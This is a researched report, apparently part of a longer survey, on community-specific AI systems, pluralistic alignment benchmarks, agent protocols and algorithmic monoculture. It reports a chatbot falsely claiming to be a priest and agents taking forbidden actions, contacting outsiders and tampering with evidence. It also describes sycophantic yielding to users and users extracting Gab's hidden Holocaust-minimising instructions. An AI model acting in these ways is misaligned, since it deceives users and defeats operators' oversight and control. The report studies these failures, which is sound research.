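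The number of people involved is also unclear. Zerhoudi and colleagues linked agents to 106,916 accounts on X, almost all of which controlled one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71% of those accounts had no profile text and only a default picture, and the median account had no followers, so one person could have opened many of them.

Moltbook is a poor test of whether different communities' systems can coexist because most of its agents did not represent a community. Many described themselves simply as AI assistants.

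### Systems built for particular communities

Some groups have built systems to their own norms. The table describes four of the better-documented ones, using details that their makers or journalists published around the time of development or launch.

| System | Who set the norms | What it runs on | How the norms got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku Media's speech recognition for te reo Māori | A Māori broadcaster in New Zealand | Speech models that the broadcaster trained with open-source tools | Speakers' consent and a licence that limits use of the data |
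| Magisterium AI, a Catholic assistant | Longbeard, a private company, using the Catholic Church's documents | Existing language models | The system searches Church documents and cites them in its answers |
| Apertus, a Swiss national model | Researchers at two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre | Its own base model, trained from scratch | Training against a written charter |
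| Truth Search AI, on the social network Truth Social | Trump Media, which owns the network | The AI company Perplexity's search service | A choice of which sources to use |

There seems to be no record of any of these systems clashing with another group's system. The known disputes are between people, or between a system and the group it was supposed to represent.

Te Hiku Media collected about 300 hours of Māori speech in ten days in 2018, with the help of some 2,500 people. It regards itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner, and it lets others use them only for purposes that respect Māori values and benefit Māori people. So its norms mostly concern who may build what with the data, not what a speech recogniser should output. In 2023, its staff criticised OpenAI for training Whisper, a general-purpose speech model, on more than a thousand hours of audio that OpenAI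 had listed as Māori. They objected that OpenAI had taken the language from the web without its speakers' consent. The two speech systems did not have to interact, but Whisper may have depended on data that Te Hiku Media's community would have refused to provide.

Magisterium AI relies on texts that Catholics already recognise as authoritative, which makes its norms unusually easy to check. But a system that a group builds for its own members can still break the group's rules. In 2024, the organisation Catholic Answers launched Father Justin, a chatbot that appeared as a priest. It told users that it was a real priest and offered to absolve their sins, which no program can do under Catholic teaching. Within days, Catholic Answers had removed the title "Father" and the priest's collar.

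Apertus's developers, who released the model in 2025, wrote a charter based on Swiss values such as neutrality and consensus, and checked it with a small survey of Swiss residents. Another language model scored possible answers to contested questions by how well they fit the charter, and the developers trained Apertus on the scores, which changes the model itself rather than only its instructions. But a country contains many communities, and a charter that favours consensus may not suit those that want their assistant to take sides.

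Truth Search AI, a light adaptation of Perplexity's system, shows that choosing a system's sources does not settle what it will say. When it launched in August 2025, the news site Axios found that its answers relied heavily on Fox News and other conservative outlets, while Perplexity's public service cited a wider range for the same questions. Reporters nevertheless got it to contradict Donald Trump, Truth Social's most famous user, on tariffs and the 2020 election. Gab shaped its chatbot Arya more directly, through hidden instructions. In 2024, users got Arya to repeat them, revealing an instruction to treat accounts of the Holocaust as exaggerated.

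These four systems differ widely in their norms and methods, but all mainly serve people who ask them something or speak to them. None has the ongoing role of bargaining with another community's system.

### What agent communication standards settle

Such bargaining is becoming technically easier. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives AI applications a common way to connect to outside tools and data. A hospital could use it to let an assistant look up appointments. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different makers exchange messages and tasks.

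The two irrigation districts could use A2A as follows:

1. The second district's agent publishes a card that lists what it can do and how others must identify themselves.
2. The first district's agent reads the card, identifies itself and sends a request to adopt schedule B.
3. The second agent reports that it is working on the request, needs more information, has completed it or rejects it.

A rejection is a valid message. The standard ensures that the first agent recognises it as a rejection, but not that the agents go on to find schedule S or toss a coin. It also doesn't determine whether the first district may open its gates anyway. Agents can discuss fairness in their messages, and developers can add fields for declaring norms, but the districts would still have to agree on what to do when the declarations conflict.

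Permissions help a little more. With either standard, a district could let its neighbour's agent read the reservoir level but not operate the gates, which would stop the agent from taking water directly. This works because it is clear who owns the gates. Ownership of the disputed water is unsettled, so neither district can resolve the dispute by setting permissions on its own computer.

A2A also lets agents cooperate without revealing their internal workings, which protects trade secrets and private data. However, the renegotiation method of DiGiovanni and colleagues requires agents to have access to each other's code. A2A does not provide this access, so the districts would have to arrange it separately.

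Common message formats do not provide the shared rules that Lee and colleagues say a society of agents needs. Wikipedia's bots had a common format from the start because they all edited the same kind of page, but they also had an approvals committee and discussion pages.

### Why the lack of recorded conflict is weak evidence

Few systems built by different communities negotiate with one another yet, so serious conflicts have had few chances to occur. If two systems made 300 independent deals without a serious conflict, that would rule out, with 95% confidence, a conflict rate above about 1%. Ten such deals would rule out only rates above about 26% at the same confidence level.

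Even a long record without conflict could overstate how well the systems coexist, because communities will probably connect their systems first to those of partners they already trust, and for easy tasks such as booking a meeting room. Operators may also keep failures private. Wikipedia's conflicts are well known only because it publishes every edit and most of the arguments about them, whereas a failed negotiation between a hospital's system and an insurer's might never become public.

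More informative records would cover dealings that both communities need and cannot easily avoid. They would include the offers each system rejected, the reasons it gave, and whether people had to step in. Without the reasons, a researcher could treat every rejected offer as a conflict of norms, repeating the early mistake about Wikipedia's bots.

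## Tests of one general-purpose model serving many communities

Communities would have less need for separate systems if one general-purpose model could follow each community's norms when working for that community. Such a model would also avoid the blandness of behaving the same way everywhere. Researchers call this goal *pluralistic alignment* and have begun to measure how close current models come to it.

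### Three aims for one model

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three aims that a model serving many communities could have. Suppose somebody asks the model who should get a river's water in a drought. In a survey of people along the river, 60% say the farms that would grow the most with it, 30% say the farms closest to failing, and 10% say the farms with the oldest water rights.

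- *Overton pluralism* means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The model would describe all three positions and the reasons for each.
- *Steerable pluralism* means answering faithfully from a perspective that somebody has specified. If the model knew it was working for the irrigation district that protects whoever is worse off, it would name the farms closest to failing.
- *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does. Over 100 conversations, the model would name the most productive farms about 60 times, the failing farms 30 times and the farms with the oldest rights 10 times.

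Each aim requires someone to make a contested choice about which answers count as reasonable, which perspectives the model may adopt, or whose opinions it should match. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) add in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* that matching a population's opinions can reproduce the inequalities that shaped those opinions. A survey of landowners along the river would probably give different percentages from a survey of farm workers.

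Steerable pluralism comes closest to what a specialised system does, but it does not produce a joint decision. Sorensen and colleagues discuss a family of welfare functions that shows why. If *n* parties get benefits *j*₁ to *j*ₙ, the value of an outcome is

*w* = (Σ*j*ᵢ^(1−α) / *n*)^(1/(1−α))

where α measures aversion to inequality. When α is 1, the formula becomes the *n*th root of the product of the benefits.

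In the river game, schedule B gives the districts 4 and 1, and schedule S gives them 2 each. At α = 0, the formula is a simple average, so B scores 2.5 and S scores 2. As α rises, S's score stays at 2 while B's falls, reaching 2 at α = 1 and approaching 1 as α rises further. One model could therefore represent both districts' norms as two settings of α, but somebody would still have to choose the setting for the schedule they share.

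### How averaging can erase minority views

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually has two steps. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and it gives every answer a single score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A, 20% prefer answer B, and the original model gives both equally often. In the standard version of this method, the two answers' scores differ by ln(0.8/0.2), or ln 4. In the trained model's output, A is then 4^(1/β) times as common as B, where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, B still makes up 20% of the answers. If β is 0.25, A is 256 times as common and B makes up only 0.4%, even though the reward model has learned the split between raters correctly.

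Developers can also lose minority views earlier, when they prepare training data. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that training datasets often leave out examples on which raters disagree, as if the disagreement were an error. In a pilot with 91 synthetic prompts and four models, they found that only 13.7% of responses properly handled conflicting aims, disagreement between affected groups or missing information. They present the pilot as a demonstration, not a measurement of how often models fail in general.

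Sorensen and colleagues compared several models' answers to survey questions before and after such training. Their distance measure is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution. For Gemma 7B, a small open model, the distance to Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52, and the distance to Japanese people's answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51. The two countries' answers were only 0.26 apart. The distance also rose in nearly all the other comparisons.

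These were small models from 2024 or earlier, and the measure penalises models that always give the majority's answer. Such models fail at distributional pluralism, but they may still be steerable, because a model that rarely expresses a minority view unprompted may express it well when asked.

### How well models follow a named community

*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one model can serve many communities. It used 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit communities, such as one for parents and one for people who have chosen not to have children. GPT-4o was given samples of each pair's comments, with the communities' names removed, and wrote multiple-choice questions and picked the answer that fitted each community. To test a model by prompting, the researchers showed it 12 examples of how the community answered other questions on the same topic.

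The best of the 13 models chose the expected answer about 65% of the time, compared with 81% for human annotators. The real gap may be smaller, because the annotators chose between only two options, while the researchers' sample question for models has at least three. Larger models did better, and giving a model examples helped more than relying on what it already knew about the community.

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) covered far more communities, 6,919 in all, and used Reddit members' votes instead of answers written by a language model. Each of 17 models received a profile of a community, a post and about four real comments, and had to pick the comment that members liked best. Guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time. In another task, the models received information on how a community had voted and had to identify the community from a list.

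| Model | Picked the preferred comment | Identified the community |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.3% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 48.5% |
| Grok-4 | 37.3% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% | 47.4% |

DeepSeek-V3 scored highest at predicting which comments a community would prefer, with 40.3%. Several models were much better at identifying a community than at predicting what it would like. GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy at identifying communities when the researchers hid the votes, so it was probably relying on topic and wording.

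The low scores do not mean that models misunderstand communities 60% of the time, because a comment can also collect votes for coming early or being funny. Lin and Wei give no human score for comparison. STEER-BENCH can only test differences that GPT-4o detected. Neither study measures what a community enforces, though Lin and Wei suggest that moderation records could help.

Models did much worse with communities that had few subscribers than with popular ones, even though every community came with a profile. Part of the gap could be noise, because small communities cast fewer votes, which makes their favourite comments less certain. Models did better when given a summary of a community's posts instead of its basic description, and better still with the original conversations. A small community might therefore get better service by supplying its own records, if it has them and is willing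 to share them with the provider.

A model can also give a correct answer with a poor understanding of the norm behind it. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) measured both whether models reached the right decision and how closely they followed an organisation's way of deciding. In one field, models with similar accuracy differed widely in how faithfully they followed the organisation's values. Such models might act very differently in cases the test did not cover.

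### Prompting compared with training

Lin and Wei also trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the preferences of many Reddit communities. This training made its predictions of individuals' answers to a social survey more accurate than prompting with each person's background did. In most subject areas, training also worked better than giving the model past statements from people with the same background, but the statements worked better for questions about social inequality.

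This is some evidence that training teaches a model things about groups that a short description leaves out. But the trained model had learned from many communities at once, so it was more like an improved general-purpose model than one community's own system. A community choosing between training a small model and prompting a much stronger one would need a test that compares the two directly, preferably on its own past decisions.

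Training on local preferences does not remove disagreement within a community either. *LIVS* (2025) adapted an image model to local people's preferences about public spaces, using criteria those people had helped to choose. Roughly half of the comparisons between images were neutral, which the paper attributes to persistent tensions between local needs. Some people may also have seen little difference between the images.

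### Steering under pressure

A community needs its system to follow a norm no matter how a user words the request. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models in three dilemmas. In one, a financial company tells its assistant to send customers a link to the privacy policy, but a customer clearly wants a direct answer. The researchers wrote five versions of each dilemma that differed only in wording, set the stakes at five levels, and ran each combination 100 times.

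Changing only the wording shifted how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one dilemma. With 100 runs per combination, chance could not plausibly explain such gaps. Two communities could therefore write the same norm in different words and get systems that behave differently.

The researchers also resolved each dilemma by adding information that showed everyone involved wanted the same thing and the relevant authority allowed it. In the privacy case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did what everyone wanted in only about 72% of these runs. It sometimes still answered directly after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. GPT-5.4 got all of these cases right, although its choices were inconsistent when the dilemma was unresolved.

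A model's training can also lead it to override its instructions. *ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) told agents to summarise and log a company's confidential documents, half of which revealed wrongdoing. The agents could also export, delete or alter files and send emails. GPT-5-mini took a forbidden action or contacted outsiders in 0.3% of runs, while four small open models with safety training did so in 43% to 48%. Some of these rates differ between the paper's text and tables, but by far less than the gap between GPT-5-mini and the open models.

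An agent is sometimes right to report wrongdoing, and a company should not be able to hide a danger to the public by calling secrecy a community norm. But agents also tampered with evidence more often when the documents revealed wrongdoing (32.2% of runs, compared with 9.9%), which is hard to explain as concern for the public. Keluskar and colleagues argue that organisations at least need to be able to predict what their agents will do.

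Removing a model's safety training does not reliably make it follow a community's rules. Keluskar and colleagues tested versions of the open models with their refusal behaviour removed. Gemma's rate of contacting outsiders about wrongdoing fell from 43.4% to 6.9%, but Llama's overall rate of forbidden actions in those cases rose from 61.6% to 86.3%.

Users can exert pressure too. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that a model can look pluralistic across all its conversations because it agrees with whoever is talking to it. In their small tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o often moved towards the user's position without giving good reasons for the change. If a district's assistant behaved this way, a persistent farmer from the other district could talk it out of the rule it was supposed to represent.

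All of these tests are short. Libert and colleagues examined a single decision at the end of a scripted exchange, and Keluskar and colleagues gave their agents one set of documents at a time. Errors could accumulate in longer work. If steps were independent, an agent with a 99% chance of following a norm at each step would complete 100 steps without a breach only 37% of the time. Ratto and colleagues recommend that developers check an agent's work from start to finish, including which role it was playing and when it asked people for help.

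### The claim that fair alignment is impossible

Libert and colleagues also say that no single system can be fairly aligned to several stakeholders, and refer to a separate manuscript, *Unified AI alignment is impossible* (2026), for the argument. They connect the problem to a kind of paradox that the economist Amartya Sen described in 1970. Sen's theorem assumes that:

- the rule for choosing must work whatever preferences people have;
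- if everybody prefers one option to another, the rule must respect that;
- at least two parties each have the final say over some matter of their own.

These requirements can contradict each other. Suppose a shared teaching assistant is licensed to teach a controversial novel in only one school, and can teach it in a strict religious school, in a secular school, or in neither. The religious school would most like nobody to read the novel, but would rather teach it critically to its own pupils than have the secular school teach it. The secular school would most like the religious school's pupils to read it, because it thinks they need it most. Its second choice is to teach the novel to its own pupils, and its last choice is for neither school to teach it.

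The religious school has the final say over its own pupils, so teaching the novel at neither school beats teaching it at the religious school. The secular school has the same right over its pupils, so teaching the novel there beats teaching it at neither. But both schools would rather the novel be taught at the religious school than at the secular one. Every option loses to another, so no choice meets all three requirements.

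One reply is to ignore each school's wishes about the other's pupils. The secular school would then teach the novel, and each school would have decided for itself. This gives up the requirement to respect unanimous preferences, which seems an acceptable loss when those preferences are partly about other people's affairs. Libert and colleagues mention that the paradox is also avoided if all stakeholders agree on an option and the relevant authorities permit it. Their resolved dilemmas meet that condition.

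A model can also avoid the problem by answering each community separately, as long as the answers do not affect anyone else. This would work for two schools that each have their own licence, but not for communities that share a river with a single schedule.

Dividing the work among several systems does not remove the problem either. Chaki and colleagues apply a related theorem by Kenneth Arrow to negotiating agents and conclude that no debate procedure can guarantee a collectively fair outcome. Arrow's theorem covers rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options, but not rules that compare how much each party gains, such as the two districts' welfare functions. The districts still disagree about which of those functions to use, and the theorem provides no basis for choosing one.

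The impossibility results therefore do little to favour many systems over one. They show that no single method can be guaranteed to satisfy every requirement in every case, but good arrangements may still be possible in most cases. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) proposes asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve this, with institutions continuing to negotiate the answers. He also argues that conflicts between values grow as models become more general and serve more varied people. If so, a single model for everyone would need especially good institutions to negotiate those conflicts.

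### What the provider controls

The provider of a general-purpose model sets its defaults and limits, and can change them for everyone at once. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. A school and a clinic using the model would both have received the update without asking for it, but they would also have received the correction automatically.

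Bao and colleagues argue that dominant actors can shape which preferences models learn because they control computing power, data and institutions. A community cannot easily undo that influence by writing a better prompt.

However, a shared provider could settle some conflicts that separate systems might not. If both irrigation districts used the same provider, the provider could make a visible coin toss the default whenever their systems chose different schedules. Both districts would do better than with no joint schedule, and neither would have to change what it considers fair. The provider would have to add this rule, because sharing a model does not guarantee coordination.

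The districts might have good reasons to distrust such a provider, which could favour the larger customer and might see both sides' confidential instructions. LaCroix distinguishes the people and companies on whose behalf a system acts from the others it affects. Farmers further downstream might be among those others, with no contract with the provider. A river authority could require two separate systems to use the same coin toss, and it would answer to people along the river. The provider's main advantage is that it could introduce the rule before the districts had set up their own authority.

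### Capability and cost

Communities that want more control often build on open models, because they can keep their own copies unchanged. Edwards and Emberson reported in May 2026 that open models lagged behind the best closed ones by about four months. This lag is a modest disadvantage for an assistant that explains a community's customs, but it could matter more in a negotiation, where agents built on some base models have secured much less of the gains than agents built on others.

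Keeping a system up to date may be a bigger problem than the initial lag. If a community adapts the best open model and replaces it a year later, its system starts four months behind and is 16 months behind by the time it is replaced. The best open models tend to be very large, so a small community might have to rent computers or accept a weaker model.

Training can take little computing. In the part of their study that used training instead of prompting, Chen and colleagues had an average of only about 190 examples per community. Two passes through them, in batches of eight, take about 50 training steps, though the researchers used eight high-end processors. Getting good examples may cost more than the computing, because a community's own members would need to write or at least check them.

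Prompts are easier to maintain than custom-trained models, because a community can move the same text to a newer model in an afternoon. It would still have to test the new model, given how much a change of wording can affect behaviour. A community that has trained its own model has to repeat both the training and the tests.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, in which a large general-purpose model draws on models trained for particular communities, and another model summarises the results. Each community could maintain its own small model while the provider improved the large one. But whoever controlled the summarising model would decide how much of each community's view reached the user.

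## Shared and independent errors in one model and in many

If both irrigation districts used the same provider, a common rule could stop their systems from submitting different schedules. But if the provider's model misjudged how much snow would melt in spring, both districts would plan for the wrong amount of water, and neither would have another forecast to check against. Researchers call it a monoculture when many decision makers rely on one model, and a polyculture when each relies on a different one. The terms come from farming, where a single disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop.

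### How a more accurate algorithm can lower total welfare

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available.

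A simpler example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the two irrigation districts each need an engineer, and the candidates are Ana, who would be worth 10 to either district, Ben, worth 4, and Cal, worth 3. The correct ranking is Ana, Ben, Cal, but an evaluator that misses Ana's strengths ranks them Ben, Cal, Ana. Each district's own evaluator makes this error 20% of the time, independently of the other's. A shared program makes it only 8% of the time.

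If both districts use the program, neither hires Ana when it is wrong, which happens 8% of the time. If each district uses its own evaluator, she goes unhired only when both evaluators are wrong, which happens 4% of the time. The table shows the average value of the engineer a district hires.

| This district uses | Other district uses the program | Other district uses its own evaluator |
|---|---|---|
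| The shared program | 6.72 | 7.30 |
| Its own evaluator | 6.58 | 6.86 |

Each district does better using the program, whatever the other does. Both therefore use it and get 6.72, but they would have got 6.86 if both had kept their own evaluators.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for private evaluators of any accuracy, there is a more accurate shared algorithm that has this effect. Their proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the person ranked first in either one must still be better, on average, than the person ranked second in it. The firm that chooses second must also do better, on average, when the firm that chooses first uses a less accurate ranking. A good enough algorithm still benefits everybody, which in the example means a program that makes the mistake less than 4% of the time.

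The loss in the example is only about 2%. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025) extended the model to any number of firms and sources of advice. They prove that when each firm does what is best for itself, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what it would be under the best possible arrangement. This requires, roughly, that every source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. A strong prejudice against some group could break that condition, and the loss then has no general limit.

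### The same people rejected everywhere

Monoculture also affects who is harmed by mistakes. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a qualified candidate with probability 0.1. If their systems err independently, all five reject the candidate with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 cases, compared with once in 10 if they share one system.

If 100,000 qualified people apply to all five employers, they receive about 50,000 wrongful rejections whether the employers use independent systems or share one. Independent systems spread these rejections over about 41,000 people, nearly all of whom get an offer from another employer. A shared system rejects the same 10,000 people at all five employers.

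Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call it a systemic failure when every decision maker fails the same person. They divide the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if failures were independent. A result of 1 means that failures coincide as often as they would by chance. The five employers with a shared system would score 0.1/0.00001, or 10,000.

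The researchers tested whether sharing training data raises this score, using standard research datasets rather than real hiring decisions. With US census data, for example, they trained three models, each to predict a different fact about a person, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The models learned either from the same people's records or from separate samples of the same population. Accuracy was about the same both ways, but models that shared data generally failed the same people more often. In the census data, failures clustered on individuals much more than on racial groups, so an audit that only compared error rates between groups could miss this clustering.

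Sharing a base model had mixed effects on whether systems failed together. In tests with photographs of faces, models trained from scratch failed together more than models built on a shared base, perhaps because the base had already learned from a much wider range of images. In tests with text, which could only compare groups, failures overlapped most when developers left the base unchanged and trained a small classifier on top. Fine-tuning the whole base reduced the overlap, but so did a method that changed less than 0.1% of it. How much of a model a community changes is therefore a poor guide to whether its system will fail independently.

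Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish two reasons why models trained on the same data might all fail the same person. If the failure comes from randomness in training, training again on the same data can produce a model that gets the person right. If the data contain nobody like that person, training again may not help. For example, a random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population, while a sample of 500 has a chance below 1%. If every model fails a small community, better data may therefore help more than additional models.

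### How far language models' errors coincide

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) re-examines two influential attempts to measure how alike language models are. Kim and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and compared how often the models picked the same wrong answer with how often they would by chance. Goel and colleagues measured how much models agreed beyond what their accuracy alone would predict. Both methods suggest that models are very similar, even when they come from different developers.

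Jo and colleagues argue that such findings depend on what level of agreement a researcher considers normal. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the questions. But suppose each model gets 95% right on an easy half of the questions and 65% right on a hard half. The models would then agree 72.5% of the time, even if their errors were independent within each half.

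The researchers reanalysed the answers of 72 models on one test and 451 on another. Once they accounted for each question's difficulty, the excess agreement shrank sharply and in some cases became slightly negative.

This does not show that the models are independent, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from how the models performed. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it just look hard. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess agreement when they analysed OpenAI's models alone, but it appeared as they added other developers' models. They also prove that enough hidden factors such as difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement. There is therefore no single correct figure for how far errors coincide across developers.

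The adjustment for difficulty matters less to people who depend on the models. In the example with easy and hard questions, both models are wrong on 6.25% of questions, compared with 4% if difficulty did not vary. If both models miss a patient's rare illness, the patient is just as badly served whether the cause is the models' similar training or the difficulty of recognising the illness. But the cause affects which remedy might work. Another developer's model might help if the first two have similar training, but probably not if the illness is hard for any model to recognise.

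### The case for a single system

Manish Raghavan, who helped start the debate with the 2021 hiring model, also co-wrote its most detailed rebuttal. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the kind of calculation used for the five employers because it assumes that an employer hires everybody who passes a fixed mark. Employers usually have a fixed number of jobs. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether employers share a ranking or use separate ones. With a shared ranking, an employer whose favourite has already taken another job moves down the list.

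Many separate systems can also exclude people. Someone ranked second by every system will get no job if each employer has one vacancy and a different first choice. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture does not clearly exclude any social group more than polyculture does. If every available algorithm is extremely biased against one group or another, a monoculture is certain to shut out a whole group, while a polyculture may not. If no algorithm is that biased, only a polyculture can shut out a whole group.

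They accept that several independent judgements contain more information than one, but argue that a single system can use all of it if developers build it as an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models. They tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates, where each estimate of a candidate's value included some random error. Firms hired the best people when they all used the average of everyone's estimates. They did slightly worse when each firm used its own estimate, and worse still when they all relied on one individual estimate.

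Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture concerns exploration. A hiring platform might stop showing a good candidate because the first few recruiters happened to scroll past. If recruiters use several platforms that don't share information, another platform may give the candidate a better start. In simulations of this problem, separate systems beat an ordinary shared one. But an ensemble chose better candidates than the separate systems did, and society learned about as much about which candidates were best.

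Much of the dispute arises because the two sides compare different things. Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result concerns a shared algorithm that is only somewhat better than the private evaluators, whereas an ensemble combines all the private evaluators' information. Hedden and Raghavan admit that an ensemble may be impractical, because firms collect different information about candidates and combining it may cost too much.

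Both sides' models also tend to assume that separate systems make independent errors. If those errors overlap, polyculture and ensembles both lose some of their advantage. Averaging five equally good estimates reduces the typical error by 55% if their errors are independent, but by only 23% if half of the variance in each estimate's error is common to all five.

The assumption of a fixed number of places suits hiring, but not much of what communities' systems do. If five clinics' assistants all fail to recognise the same illness, no other patient gets a better diagnosis as a result. The calculation for the five employers fits this case well. Hedden and Raghavan limit their argument about exclusion to settings such as jobs, loans and college places, and leave medicine to future work.

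An ensemble also works better for facts than for norms. The two irrigation districts could both benefit from averaging their forecasts of the river's flow. If they averaged their ideas of fairness, they would get a rule neither had chosen, and they would have to agree on how much weight to give each side.

### Community systems on a shared base

If a Catholic school's AI tutor and a trade union's AI adviser share a base model, they might differ in tone, in the subjects they avoid and in what they say about marriage, but both might misread the same kind of legal clause. There is no particular reason to expect training on a community's norms to make a system better at reading contracts.

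Even a small flaw in a shared base model can make several systems much more likely to fail together. Suppose five communities' systems each fail in 10% of cases. In 1% of all cases, the base model causes all five to fail at once, and their other failures are independent. All five then fail together in about 1 in 100 cases. This is about 1,000 times as often as if all their failures were independent, even though the base model causes only a tenth of each system's failures.

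If the communities' systems share a base model, an attacker who finds wording that gets past that model's safeguards could try it on every system, and some communities might have no staff to notice.

This does not mean that every community should train its own model, because a small community would probably get a less accurate one. Five independent systems that each failed in 30% of cases would all fail in only about one case in 400. But a person who used only one of them would get a wrong answer three times as often as with a system that failed in 10% of cases. Independence mainly helps people who can get a second opinion. A community could therefore use the common base for most purposes and check its most important answers with a model from another developer or with a person.

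Models from different developers can still make the same errors, because developers often train on overlapping data. Xu and colleagues similarly found that giving each agent in a group a different model only slightly increased the diversity of the group's cultural values.

### When likeness helps agents coordinate

Systems that reason similarly can have an advantage when they must make the same choice without communicating. If the irrigation districts had to pick a day to clean their canal and their messages failed, two copies of one model might well pick the same day. But if each district wanted to draw water when the other did not, this similarity could lead both to open their gates at once.

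Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested both situations with 16 language models and 301 people. They asked for simple answers, such as the name of a city or a colour. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for matching an unseen partner's answer or for differing from it. The table shows how often partners gave the same answer.

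| Goal | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

When copies of one model had to give different answers, they gave the same answer less than half as often as when any answer would do. They still matched much more often than people did, and different models matched less often than copies. Results also varied widely between models. When they were supposed to differ, two copies of Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93% of the time, while two copies of DeepSeek-R1 did so 11% of the time.

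The models' written reasoning often included the right strategy, choosing something obscure, but copies of a model can settle on the same obscure answer. They were better at giving different answers when the researchers told them to list many valid answers and pick one at random. A more random setting for generating text also helped, but it made them worse at giving matching answers, so no single setting would work best for a community in every situation.

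When agents in a market are alike, they can crowd into the same choice. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 language-model agents choose among 20 carriers in a simulated freight market. On the first day, GPT agents sent between 34 and 38 of their 50 requests to the same carrier, which could not serve them all. Claude and Gemini agents also chose that carrier more often than any other. The carrier may have been a good choice for each agent, so the result shows that models from different developers can make similar choices, not that they make the same errors.

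Splitting the agents among the three developers had no clearly detectable effect on the crowding. Showing how much capacity each carrier had left reduced the concentration of business by a third and doubled the shippers' gains.

Baek, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, reach a similar conclusion about employers that share a ranking of applicants. If they all interview the same top people, most interviews lead to no hire. They can do much better by avoiding each other's targets; with many applicants and few interviews, five employers could together hire up to nearly five times as many people. But an employer would need hundreds of observations to learn from its own records where competition was weaker, so the platform has to publish that information. Similarly, a river authority could prevent some crowding at the gates by showing each district how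 much water the other had requested for each hour, even if both used the same model.

### The three arrangements compared

The table compares one general-purpose model with specialised systems built on a shared base and with systems built independently. The single model is assumed not to be an ensemble.

| Arrangement | Clashes of norms | Shared failure | Concentration of control |
|---|---|---|---|
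| One general-purpose model for everyone | The provider can add a common rule for settling clashes, but communities may reject its defaults | Highest risk, because a flaw in the model can affect every community at once | Highest, because one provider sets the defaults and limits for everyone |
| Many systems on one shared base | Systems can clash wherever communities have given them different norms, though the base model's provider could add a common rule | Flaws in the base can affect every community, but adaptation may remove some of them | Divided, because communities shape conduct while the provider sets the guardrails; communities have more control if they run their own copies |
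| Many independent systems | Systems can clash, and communities need a court or another shared authority to settle disputes | Lowest risk if data and methods really differ, but each system may be less accurate | Lowest, provided that enough communities can afford to build and maintain their own systems |
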